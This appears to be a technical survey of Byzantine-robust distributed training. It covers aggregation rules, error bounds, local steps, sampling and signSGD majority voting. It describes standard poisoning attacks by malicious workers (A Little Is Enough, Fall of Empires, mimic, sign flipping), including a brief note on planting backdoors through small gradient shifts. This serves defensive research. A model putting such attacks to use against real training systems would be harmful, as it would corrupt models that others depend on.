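# Byzantine-robust distributed training with local steps, compressed gradients and stale updates

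## Robust distributed training and three ways of making it cheaper

Byzantine-robust distributed training is the study of how to train one machine learning model on many computers when some may send false results. Engineers spread training over many machines because a single machine would take too long, or because the data belong to many owners who will not share them. Using more machines makes it more likely that one will fail or that an attacker will control one. Since 2017, researchers have found methods that provably tolerate a minority of such machines. They proved most of these results for a resource-intensive kind of training, in which every machine sends a complete, up-to-date message in every round.

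The usual arrangement has one server and n workers. The server holds the model, which for present purposes is a list θ of d numbers, the parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss, again a list of d numbers, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent repeats one simple round many thousands of times. The server sends θ to the workers. Each worker draws a small random batch from its own data, computes the gradient on that batch and sends it back. The server averages the n gradients and moves the model a short way in the opposite direction:

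θ_new = θ_old − γ · (average of the n gradients)

Here γ is the step size. Because the batch is random, a worker's gradient is the gradient on its whole dataset plus noise with variance at most σ².

A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) mentions stalled processes and skewed samples of data as possible causes besides malice. Its proofs nevertheless assume the worst case, in which the f Byzantine workers know the server's rule, see what the honest workers are about to send, and coordinate their own messages. They also assume that the server is reliable.

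A plain average has no defence against such workers. Suppose nine honest workers report the value 1 for some coordinate and a tenth wants the average to be −5. It can send −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works on every weighted sum with non-zero weights, in any number of dimensions, so a single Byzantine worker can dictate every step of the training. Picking the one message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. The first can send a distant vector to shift the centre of all the messages, and the second can send that centre, which the rule then selects.

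### What a robust rule guarantees

A robust aggregation rule F replaces the average. The now common definition comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know which workers are honest, and one of these sets is the honest one. For that set, the quantity that κ multiplies is the honest spread: the mean squared distance of the honest messages from their own average. If all honest workers send the same vector, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that vector. The more they disagree, the further a false message can pull the result. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and no rule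 has a finite one unless honest workers outnumber Byzantine ones.

Four rules recur throughout the literature. Allouah and colleagues proved the coefficients below, which are shown with their values for ten workers, two of them Byzantine.

| Rule | What it returns | Proved κ | n = 10, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | the median of the reported values, separately in each coordinate | 4(1 + f/(n−2f))² | 7.1 |
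| Trimmed mean | in each coordinate, the average after dropping the f largest and f smallest values | (6f/(n−2f)) · (1 + f/(n−2f)) | 2.7 |
| Geometric median | the point with the smallest sum of distances to all messages | 4(1 + f/(n−2f))² | 7.1 |
| Krum | the single message closest, in summed squared distance, to its n − f nearest neighbours | 6(1 + f/(n−2f)) | 8 |

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 here, and the reason explains much of what attackers do. Suppose eight workers report 0 and two report 1. If the eight are the honest ones, the honest spread is zero and the rule must return 0. But the honest workers could instead be the two that reported 1 and six of those that reported 0. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest spread is 0.1875. The rule receives the same ten messages in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of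 the spread. In the second case, the Byzantine workers are inconspicuous because they report the same value as the majority, and the rule discards two honest workers whose data happens to be unusual.

If we scale the example so that the honest spread is 0.09, honest messages typically lie 0.3 from their average. Even with the best possible κ, the aggregate can be off by √(0.09/3), or about 0.17. The proved coefficients allow an error of 0.49 for the trimmed mean and 0.80 for the two medians, the latter well over twice the typical distance of an honest message. These guarantees are loose with so few workers.

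Researchers have recently begun to study how much of that looseness comes from the rules and how much from the proofs. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a rule's κ* as the smallest coefficient for which the inequality holds, and bound it from above and below. For Krum with ten workers, two of them Byzantine, their results put κ* between 1 and 7.8. They also give the first bounds for MultiKrum, a variant popular with practitioners that averages the m messages with the best Krum scores instead of keeping only one. With m = n − f, its κ* lies between 1.3 and 4.4. The true values may be much lower than the table suggests, but neither can be as low as 1/3.

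Some aggregation rules can introduce error even when every worker is honest. With f = 0, the trimmed mean is the ordinary average and its κ is zero, but the formulas still give 4 for the medians and 6 for Krum. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show that this can matter in practice. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 16 honest workers, using data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Under the median-type rules, the model learned only the two most common digits and its accuracy stayed at about 75%, because gradients from the rarer digits looked like outliers. The trimmed mean avoided this limit, as did their own rule, centered clipping, which starts from the previous round's aggregate and caps how far any one message can pull the new aggregate away from it.

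### The error floor

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so it is at its lowest wherever its gradient is zero. The loss of a neural network has many valleys and passes, and finding its lowest point is in general computationally intractable. Theorems therefore guarantee only a model θ̂ at which the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is small, ‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε. The average excludes the Byzantine workers' data, which may not exist. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled, but the model may still be poor, because the gradient can be small in a good valley, in a poor one, or on a pass between two.

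With Byzantine workers, ε cannot in general go to zero. While the true gradient is much longer than the error in the aggregate, a step using the aggregate still lowers the loss. Once the gradient has shrunk to the length of the error, 0.17 in the example, an attacker can choose an error that cancels it, and the model stops improving.

Allouah and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that each worker computes its gradient on all of its data, so that there is no noise, and let ζ² bound the mean squared distance of the honest workers' gradients from their average. This ζ² measures how much the workers' data differ. Suppose also that the loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. After T rounds with step size 1/L,

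‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L(L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T

where θ₀ is the starting model and L* the lowest possible value of the loss. The second term fades as training goes on. The first is the error floor. With ζ² = 0.09 and κ = 1/3 it is 0.12, a gradient of length 0.35; with the coefficient proved for the trimmed mean it is 0.96. Better algorithms can improve the constants but cannot remove the floor, because every method that works for all such losses has an error of at least the order of (f/n)ζ². The cause is the one in the example of the two outliers: a false message can look just like an honest message from a worker with rare data.

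With random batches, the expected honest spread can be as large as σ² + ζ², and a server that uses only the current round's messages has an error floor of order κ(σ² + ζ²). In ordinary training, the noise from random batches averages out over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, under attack, an error due to this noise can persist for any method that ignores which worker sent which message in earlier rounds. This includes all four rules in the table when a server applies them to fresh gradients. For each such method there is a strongly convex problem, the easiest kind, on which an error of order (f/n)σ²/μ remains however long training runs, where μ is the curvature of the loss. This holds even if all workers draw from the same data. In each round the attacker sends a deviation small enough to pass for noise. The deviations add up because they always point in the same direction,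 while honest noise changes direction from round to round and cancels.

### Why momentum helps

The remedy is to give each worker's messages a memory. Instead of its latest gradient g, an honest worker sends a running average m, its momentum:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · g

with β between 0 and 1. Written out, the message is (1 − β) times the sum g_t + βg_{t−1} + β²g_{t−2} + …. The noise in different rounds is independent, so the variances add with squared weights, and the noise part of the message has variance at most

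(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …)σ² = ((1 − β)/(1 + β)) · σ²

For β = 0.9 the factor is 1/19. If the whole honest spread of 0.09 came from noise, momentum would reduce it to about 0.005, and the displacement that the best possible κ allows would fall from 0.17 to 0.04. Momentum does not reduce an attacker's push if it is in the same direction every round, so the push begins to stand out.

Averaging gradients over time does not reduce the part of the spread that comes from ζ², because a worker with unusual data has unusual gradients in every round. In the bound of Allouah and colleagues for training with momentum, the terms with σ² shrink like 1/√T, leaving 36κζ². However, the older gradients in the average belong to older versions of the model, so β can approach 1 only if the model moves slowly. The proof links them by setting β = √(1 − 24γL).

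Momentum also requires that the server can tell workers apart and that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. If a different set could turn Byzantine in every round, the negative result of Karimireddy and colleagues would apply to every algorithm, even those with memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is easy in a data centre but harder among strangers.

Even methods that use memory need more samples when some workers are Byzantine. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) studies convex losses with all workers drawing from the same data. If f of the n workers are Byzantine, any method needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) + (f/n)²/ε² samples per worker to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. Adding workers while keeping the Byzantine fraction fixed shrinks only the first term. If that fraction is a fifth, the two terms are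 equal at n = 25, ignoring constants, and adding workers beyond that soon stops speeding up training.

### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences against a small set of attacks. In sign flipping, each Byzantine worker sends the negative of the honest average. In label flipping, each Byzantine worker follows the protocol but trains on data with wrong labels, such as a picture of a 2 labelled 7. In A Little Is Enough, it sends the honest average shifted in every coordinate by a small multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation. In Fall of Empires, it sends the honest average multiplied by 1 − η, which for η slightly above 1 is a short vector pointing in the opposite direction. Allouah and colleagues use stronger versions of the last two, in which the attacker searches in each round for the multiple that moves the server's aggregate furthest from the honest average.

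*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that hides false values within the spread of honest ones, because earlier defences were designed to detect large deviations. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the attacker needs a majority of 26 to control the median, so two honest workers must lie further out than the false value. If honest values are normally distributed, this allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations. The attacker need not see the honest messages, because it can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the corrupted workers' data. With 20% of workers corrupt, the attack degraded the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%.

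Baruch and colleagues used the same leeway to plant backdoors, which make the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs, without hurting accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bounds on the gradient offer little protection against backdoors, because they concern the average loss on honest data, and a backdoor triggered only by inputs absent from those data hardly affects that loss.

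Attacks are easier when workers hold unequal data, and Allouah and colleagues measured this effect. They trained on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and distributed the digits very unevenly. Without attackers the model reached 98% accuracy. Under the worst of five attacks it reached 27% with the trimmed mean and 10%, no better than guessing, with Krum, although all workers used momentum. They then added nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each message by the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before the aggregation rule is applied. This raised the worst-case accuracy to 79% with the trimmed mean and 70% with Krum. In theory, mixing turns a coefficient κ into at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1), which is an improvement only if fewer than about one worker in nine is Byzantine. In the experiment nearly one in four was, so the proof does not explain the measured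 gain.

### Local steps, compression and asynchrony

The discussion so far assumes that each worker sends d numbers every round and that the server waits for all of them. A model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, requires each worker to send four gigabytes per round. Roberts and Smyth (2022), in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, name communication overheads and asynchronicity among the main difficulties of distributed learning, even without attackers. Practitioners can reduce communication or waiting by using local steps, compressed gradients or stale updates, but each interferes with something the robust rules rely on.

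With local steps, a worker makes K updates to its own copy of the model and then reports the total change. This saves communication rounds, since K gradients need only one message instead of K. Between messages, the honest workers' copies drift apart, each towards its own worker's data, which adds to the spread of honest updates. However, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that summing K gradients also averages out part of the noise.

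Compression saves bandwidth within a round. A compressor shortens the gradient before the worker sends it, for instance by keeping only the sign of each coordinate or only k of the d coordinates. In the second case the compression ratio is α = d/k. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The worker picks the k coordinates at random and the server multiplies them by α, so that the result equals the original gradient on average. The expected squared error can reach α − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, or nine times at α = 10. Two honest workers with identical gradients then send different fragments, so the honest spread grows with the compression noise.

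Asynchronous training reduces the time spent waiting for slow workers. A synchronous round lasts as long as its slowest worker takes, unless the server sets a deadline. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the server uses a zero vector for a Byzantine worker that sends nothing. An asynchronous server updates the model whenever a message arrives, and the worker that sent it immediately starts on the new version. The staleness of a message is the number of updates the server has made since the version on which the worker computed its gradient, and it can be large for a slow worker. The (f, κ) inequality applies to n messages computed on the same model, but an asynchronous server may have only one message, computed on a model it has already replaced, and no others from that version to compare it with. A worker that reports more often than the others also sends more than 1/n of the messages.

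## Several local steps per round: federated robust averaging

The standard method for training with local steps is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It suits workers such as phones and hospitals, whose owners don't share their data and often have slow connections. Projects that train language models over the internet use variants of it. In each round, the server picks some workers at random, each of them trains the model for several steps on its own data, and the server averages the results. A single Byzantine worker can control this average as easily as an average of gradients. In their 2024 paper, Allouah and colleagues analysed the natural fix, which is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. They call this method federated robust averaging, or FedRo.

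A round of FedRo starts when the server picks n̂ of the n workers uniformly at random and sends them the model θ. Each honest worker i makes its own copy, θ_{i,0} = θ, and takes K steps, each on fresh random data:

θ_{i,k+1} = θ_{i,k} − γ · g_{i,k}

Here g_{i,k} is the gradient at the worker's current copy. The worker then reports its displacement, uᵢ = θ_{i,K} − θ, while a Byzantine worker may report anything. The server applies an (f̂, κ)-robust rule F, where f̂ is the number of Byzantine workers it is prepared to tolerate among the n̂, and moves the model:

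θ_new = θ + γ_s · F(u₁, …, u_n̂)

The worker step size γ determines how far the honest workers' models drift apart before the workers report to the server. How fast the server's model moves depends on Kγγ_s, so the server step size γ_s can change that speed without changing the drift. With one local step (K = 1) and every worker taking part, FedRo is ordinary robust gradient training without momentum.

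### The room that local steps give an attacker

Suppose the model is a single number x, which starts at 0, and two honest workers have the losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2. The first loss is lowest at 1, the second at −1, and their average at 0. Each local step of the first worker closes a fraction γ of its remaining distance to 1, so after K steps its displacement is 1 − (1 − γ)^K. The second worker's displacement is the negative of that. If each gradient also carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the reports look like this:

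| Local steps K | Step size γ | Kγ | Honest displacements | Noise in each report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | ±0.10 | 0.10σ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | ±0.65 | 0.22σ |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | ±0.096 | 0.03σ |

Suppose a Byzantine worker copies the first worker's report, and there is no noise. Every rule with a finite κ must then return the copied value, because the two workers that agree might be the honest ones. This moves the model by 0.10, 0.65 or 0.096 in a single round, whereas the average without the attacker would have left it at 0. How far the attacker can move the model depends mainly on K times the step size, so ten steps of 0.01 let it move the model no farther than one step of 0.1.

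Smaller steps only slow the attack down. If the Byzantine worker keeps copying, the model approaches 1 in all three settings. With ten steps of 0.01 per round, it reaches 0.63 after ten rounds, about as far as it would get in one round with steps of 0.1, and honest training slows by a similar factor. At x = 1 the gradient of the average loss is 1. Its square equals ζ², which measures how much the honest workers' data differ, and no choice of K or γ removes this part of the error.

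Splitting one large step into several smaller local steps reduces the noise in a worker's report. One step of 0.1 and ten steps of 0.01 move the worker's model about equally far, but the report after ten steps contains less than a third as much noise because the random errors of the ten batches partly cancel. An attacker that hides its changes within the noise, as in A Little Is Enough, must therefore make correspondingly smaller changes to stay hidden.

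### Why one bound shrinks with K and another grows

The proof for FedRo follows the same reasoning. If γ is at most 1/(16LK), and γγ_s at most 1/(36LK), the expected honest spread of the displacements is at most

3Kγ²σ² + 18K²γ²ζ²

The noise part grows with K and the data part with K². Since an honest displacement is roughly Kγ times a gradient, dividing by (Kγ)² converts the spread back to the scale of gradients and gives 3σ²/K + 18ζ². The robust rule multiplies this by κ, and the resulting error floor is

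165κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²)

With a rule whose κ is of order f̂/n̂, the floor is of order (f̂/n̂)(σ²/K + ζ²), or (f/n)(σ²/K + ζ²) when all workers take part. The constants are too large for the bound to predict the actual error. In the earlier example with κ = 1/3, ζ² = 0.09 and no noise, the theorem's bound gives a floor of about 30, compared with 0.12 from the bound for full gradients. The theorem is useful for showing how the floor changes with K, f and n.

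An earlier analysis gave the opposite dependence on K. Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, studied almost the same procedure with a different aggregation rule. Their server divides each displacement by the step size, which recovers the sum of the worker's K gradients up to sign. It then finds the direction in which these sums vary most, reduces the weight of the workers furthest out in that direction, and repeats until the variation is small in every direction. They chose this filter because the errors of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with √d. Their bound on the squared gradient norm has a residual of order Kσ² + Kζ², even when every worker is honest.

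The gap between the two results widens quickly as K grows. With σ² = 0.9 and ζ² = 0.09, the bracket σ²/K + ζ² in FedRo's floor falls from 0.99 at K = 1 to 0.18 at K = 10, while K(σ² + ζ²) rises from 0.99 to 9.9. The step sizes do not explain this, since both are proportional to 1/K (Data and Diggavi use 1/(8KL)).

The difference comes from the proofs. Data and Diggavi bound the variance of the sum of K gradients by K²σ², which would be right if all K random errors could point the same way. Because each step uses a fresh batch, the errors largely cancel and the variance is closer to Kσ². Their bound is also loose in a second way, which affects the ζ² term as well. In their argument for strongly convex losses, they compare the aggregation error of a whole round, whose square is of order K², with the progress of the last local step alone. FedRo's proof compares it with the progress of all K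 steps, so the factors of K cancel. The growing residual is therefore a weakness of the earlier bound, and there is no reason to think an attacker can exploit it.

Local steps improve robustness only because each message then combines more gradients. A worker could compute K gradients at the same model and report their average, which would also shrink the noise to σ²/K, but without any drift. Once K exceeds σ²/ζ², which is 10 in the example, most of the floor comes from differences in data, and further steps barely lower it.

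### Drift without an attacker

Local steps introduce another error, which occurs even when all workers are honest. If the second loss in the example becomes 3(x + 1)²/2, three times as steep, the average loss is lowest at −0.5, and honest training with one step per round settles there. With ten local steps of size 0.1, it settles at about −0.20. Each worker gets most of the way to its own minimum before it reports, so the average lies closer to the midpoint of the two minima and gives too little weight to the steeper loss. Reducing the step size to 0.01 shrinks the error, and training settles at −0.47.

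In FedRo's bound, this error is proportional to (Kγ)², so a smaller step size suppresses it. But a smaller step size also slows training, and the term for unfinished training is proportional to 1/(TKγ) when γ_s = 1. The two are in balance when Kγ shrinks like T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(−2/3). Written out, with Δ for the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, the extra drift term is of order

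[(1 − 1/K) · L²Δ²(σ²/K + ζ²)/T²]^(1/3)

The drift term is zero for K = 1 and otherwise shrinks like 1/T^(2/3) in the number of rounds T. The sampling-noise term shrinks more slowly, like 1/√(n̂T), so drift is the smaller of the two in a long run. Neither contributes to the error floor. Under attack, drift matters mainly because it limits the step size γ. The bound on the honest spread holds only for γ ≤ 1/(16LK).

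### What one displacement hides

Each round, a worker sends the server one displacement, which summarises K gradients in d numbers. From this the server cannot determine the path the worker took, the data it used, or whether it trained at all. In the first example, an honest worker that takes ten steps of 0.01 reports 0.096, and a worker that takes a single step of 0.1 reports 0.10. The server cannot tell that the second worker computed one gradient instead of ten. It also cannot tell whether an unusual displacement comes from noise, rare data, drift or malice, because the robust rule uses only the distances between reports.

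The guarantees do not depend on any of this hidden information. Data and Diggavi note that we may as well assume Byzantine workers compute honestly between reports, since they can affect training only through the vector they send. With local steps, they can do so only once every K gradients, but each false report is aggregated with honest reports that each contain K gradients' worth of movement.

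### Random samples with too many Byzantine workers

When a server samples only a few workers per round, half the sample or more can be Byzantine even if few workers in the population are, which cannot happen when every worker takes part. If 10% of a large population is Byzantine, a random sample of ten contains five or more Byzantine workers about once in 600 rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is 56%. No robust rule can cope with half the messages being false. One such round may be enough to ruin the model, because the attackers then control the aggregate.

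Allouah and colleagues derive a sample size that makes this unlikely. The chance that the number of Byzantine workers in one sample exceeds f̂ is at most e^(−n̂D), where

D = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

with a = f̂/n̂, the tolerated share, and b = f/n, the true share. D measures how far apart the two shares are. To keep the total risk over T rounds below δ, it suffices that

n̂ ≥ ln(T/δ) / D

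For 10% Byzantine workers, a tolerated share of 30%, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, D = 0.3 · ln 3 + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154 and ln(500/0.01) = 10.8, so the server needs to sample about 71 workers per round. The total number of workers does not appear in the formula, so 71 are enough whether the population is a thousand or a million. Doubling the number of rounds adds only four or five workers to the sample.

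Sampling raises the error floor. A rule that must tolerate 30% attackers has a κ of at least 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75, while one that tolerates 10% could in principle have a κ of 0.125. The best possible coefficient is therefore six times as large, even though the true share of attackers is still 10%. Smaller samples raise it further. For the same 10%, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the smallest safe sample under the paper's formula is 26 workers, with a rule that tolerates 11 of them. Such a rule has a κ of at least 11/4 = 2.75.

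Above a certain sample size, sampling more workers no longer changes the order of the error floor. With 1,000 workers and the same number of rounds and confidence, that size is 186 workers if 20% are Byzantine and 369 if 10% are. It is larger with fewer attackers because the floor is then lower, and the server needs a more representative sample to reach it.

Data and Diggavi avoid the calculation by assuming that fewer than a third of the workers in every sample are Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues object that this need not hold, but the objection matters less when the sample is large. In one of Data and Diggavi's examples, the server samples 10,000 devices from a population of ten million, of which one million are malicious. The chance that a third or more of the sample is malicious is negligible. If the server sampled only ten devices per round, the assumption would soon fail.

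### Experiments with FedRo

Allouah and colleagues tested FedRo with 150 workers on two image classification datasets, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters, and different workers held different people's writing. The CIFAR-10 photographs were spread evenly among the workers. The server applied nearest neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean.

The first test varied the sample size on FEMNIST from 1 to 56, with 30 Byzantine workers and 500 rounds. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers. The formula gives 57 for this setting, about twice what was needed. However, the experimenters set every model parameter to zero whenever a sample contained more Byzantine workers than the rule could tolerate. The test therefore measures how often such samples occur, on the assumption that one is enough to destroy the model.

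The next test reduced the number of Byzantine workers to 15 and used the smallest sample sizes the theory allows: 26 workers for 500 rounds on FEMNIST, with a tolerance of 11, and 29 workers for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 13. The attacks were sign flipping, Fall of Empires, A Little Is Enough and mimic, in which the Byzantine workers all copy one honest worker, as in the example above.

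The test of local steps used the same four attacks and varied K from 5 to 35, with a step size of 1/K so that Kγ stayed at 1. Accuracy under the stronger attacks improved as K grew, which is consistent with a floor that contains σ²/K. But workers compute seven times as many gradients per round at K = 35 as at K = 5, so the gain may come partly or wholly from the extra computation. The theorem does not cover the FEMNIST runs, which again had 30 Byzantine workers, because the server sampled only 26 workers, less than half the number the formula requires for that share of Byzantine workers.

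Data and Diggavi tested their filter on handwritten digits with 200 workers, 25 of them Byzantine. Each worker had mostly images of one digit and took K = 7 local steps before reporting. The filter did better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum under all six attacks. Since K was the same in every run, we cannot tell from these results whether the error grows with K.

### Workers that seldom take part

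FedRo does not use momentum, so σ²/K remains in its floor. Momentum needs a worker's gradients from many rounds, but in a large population the server may pick a given worker only a few times. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a method can remove the noise term in that setting. FedRo also has no protection in a round where the sample contains more Byzantine workers than it can tolerate.

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2023 by clipping gradient differences. Workers send the change in their gradient since the previous model, and the server shortens any change longer than a set limit. On a smooth loss, an honest worker's gradient changes little when the model has moved little, so the limit can be tight. Even a Byzantine majority can then shift the server's estimate only slightly in one round.

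The method needs occasional rounds with all workers participating. Allouah and colleagues note that if these rounds occur with probability p, the error floor is of order ζ²/p. To keep the computation comparable to ordinary training, p has to be about one over the number of examples each worker holds. With 500 examples per worker, the floor would be about 500ζ², ignoring constants.

A newer approach keeps old messages instead. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, have the server store the latest momentum of every worker and apply the robust rule to all n stored vectors in every round, whether or not they are fresh. Byzantine workers may dominate the sample, but they remain a minority of what the rule receives. If each worker takes part with probability p, the server and the workers update the momentum as follows:

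- for a worker in the sample, m_new = β · m_old + ((1 − β)/p) · g
- for all others, m_new = β · m_old

The factor 1/p compensates for the missed rounds. At p = 0.1, a worker contributes in one round out of ten on average and its gradient is multiplied by ten, so the expected update is the same as for ordinary momentum.

Rare participation still makes honest vectors differ, even if all workers have the same data, because some have just received a heavily weighted gradient and others have been shrinking for many rounds. If the true gradient hardly changes, this adds ((1 − β)/(1 + β)) · ((1 − p)/p) times the gradient's squared length to the honest spread, which is almost half the squared length for β = 0.9 and p = 0.1. The extra spread disappears as the gradient approaches zero, so the error floor stays at the order of (f/n)ζ² for every p. However, the extra spread does limit how many Byzantine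 workers the method can provably tolerate.

That limit is severe. In Otsuka and colleagues' example with noise-free gradients and a typical aggregation rule, the Byzantine share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), which is 0.19% at p = 0.1. They call the condition mild because the limit does not shrink to zero as participation becomes rarer. But the theorem in this form does not cover their experiments, which used 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. Even one attacker among 25 workers would be a 4% share.

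Delayed momentum aggregation nevertheless kept training at 10% participation, where Byzantine workers outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. It reached the highest accuracy in most settings, although it did poorly with some aggregation rules. Methods that applied a robust rule only to the workers sampled in the current round collapsed within the first pass through the CIFAR-10 data. A momentum version of the clipping method was usually stable but less accurate, and it sometimes failed with unequal data. None of the five attacks was designed to exploit the stored vectors, and Otsuka and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

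Storage is a practical obstacle because the server would hold about four terabytes of momentum for a thousand workers and a billion-parameter model. Each worker also computes only one gradient each time it participates, so the method's guarantee does not cover K local steps.

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a small set of trial data and weights each worker by how much its update lowers the loss on those data. The method needs only one honest worker instead of a majority, and the paper extends it to local steps and partial participation. However, its basic bound for convex losses contains an error, caused by differences in data, that does not shrink when there are fewer attackers, whereas FedRo's error floor is proportional to κ.

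Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, target ζ², the part of the floor that local steps cannot reduce. Each worker fits the model's last layer to its own data and keeps it private, and the server robustly aggregates only the updates to the layers that all workers share. The private layer absorbs differences between workers that would otherwise appear in the shared gradients, so training it locally, unlike drift, does not add to the spread of the reports. The resulting bound has no lasting term for unequal data, but it assumes that one set of shared layers, combined with a suitable last layer for each worker, can fit every honest worker's data.

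## One bit per coordinate: sign gradients with majority vote

One of the simplest compressors keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. *signSGD* (2018) proposed that workers vote with these signs. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) then showed in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* that the vote also protects against some Byzantine workers.

In each round, every worker computes a gradient on a random batch and sends +1 or −1 for each coordinate. The server adds up the votes in each coordinate and moves the model a fixed distance against the majority:

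θ_new = θ_old − γ · sign( Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) )

Sending one bit per coordinate instead of a 32-bit number reduces what each worker sends per round from four gigabytes to 125 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. The server can also return the result of the vote as one bit per coordinate.

Each worker has one vote per coordinate. The worker that earlier pulled the average of ten reports to −5 by sending −59 would now be outvoted nine to one. Since every coordinate moves by exactly γ in each round, attackers can reverse a correct step but not lengthen it, and they can reverse it only where the honest vote is close.

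Noise makes close votes common. If 11 honest workers each report the correct sign of a coordinate independently with probability 0.7, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If three of the 11 are instead attackers who always vote wrong, at least six of the other eight must be right, which happens about 55% of the time. With four attackers, the majority is right about 33% of the time, so the coordinate moves the wrong way in most rounds.

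### What the convergence theorem assumes

The vote does not satisfy the (f, κ) inequality, which requires a rule to return the common value when all honest workers agree. If they all report 0.01, the vote returns 1. Bernstein and colleagues therefore prove convergence directly, from the probability that the vote is wrong.

They assume that the loss is smooth and that all workers draw on the same data, so the workers' gradients have the same mean. Their least standard assumption is that the noise in each coordinate has a single peak and is symmetric about the true gradient. A worker is then never more likely to report the wrong sign than the right one, however small the gradient.

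Without this assumption, the vote can fail even if every worker is honest. In Bernstein and colleagues' example, a gradient coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, but each worker sends a minus sign with probability 0.9. Adding workers makes a wrong vote more likely, and with 11 workers the vote is wrong 99.97% of the time.

Bernstein and colleagues supported the assumption by plotting the gradients of three randomly chosen weights of an image classifier. The distributions were close to symmetric with one peak, but three weights are little evidence for a network with millions. The better argument is that a batch gradient averages many examples, so its noise approaches a normal distribution as the batch grows.

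Written in the notation used so far, the theorem for f Byzantine workers out of n, with f < n/2, is

( (1/T) Σₜ E‖∇L(θₜ)‖₁ )² ≤ (4/T) · [ (1/(1 − 2f/n)) · ‖σ‖₁/√n + √(‖L‖₁Δ) ]²

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values over the coordinates, σ and L are vectors of each coordinate's noise and smoothness, and Δ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The attackers increase the noise term by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f/n), which is 2.2 when three of 11 workers are attackers and 7 when three of seven are.

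The bound has no error floor, but the theorem requires every worker to use a batch of T examples in each of the T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 million gradient computations per worker.

### Blind attackers and informed ones

The theorem covers only blind multiplicative adversaries, as Bernstein and colleagues call them. Such a worker computes an honest gradient and multiplies each coordinate by a number it chose before seeing that gradient. It can rescale its gradient, randomise the signs or invert them all, but it cannot look at other workers' gradients first or push the model in a direction of its choice. The theorem therefore does not cover A Little Is Enough, mimic, or even sign flipping in its usual form, where attackers send the negative of the honest workers' average gradient.

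A blind attacker that inverts its own noisy gradient often votes for the correct sign by mistake, 30% of the time in the example with 11 workers. Three such attackers reduce the accuracy of the vote from 92% to 75%, whereas three that know the true sign reduce it to 55%. If honest workers are right with probability p, the expected share of correct votes exceeds one half by (1 − 2f/n)(p − ½), which is positive for any minority of inverters as long as p is above one half.

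Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extended the analysis to attackers that collude and know the true gradient. The most damaging thing they can do to convergence is to vote against its sign in every coordinate. Honest workers then win on average only if (1 − f/n)p > ½, or

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.7 the limit is 28.6%, so three attackers among 11 are just within it and four are beyond it. If the noise is normal, p depends only on the size of the gradient coordinate relative to its noise:

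| Gradient divided by noise | Honest worker is right | Attackers must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 49% |
| 1 | 84% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 28% |
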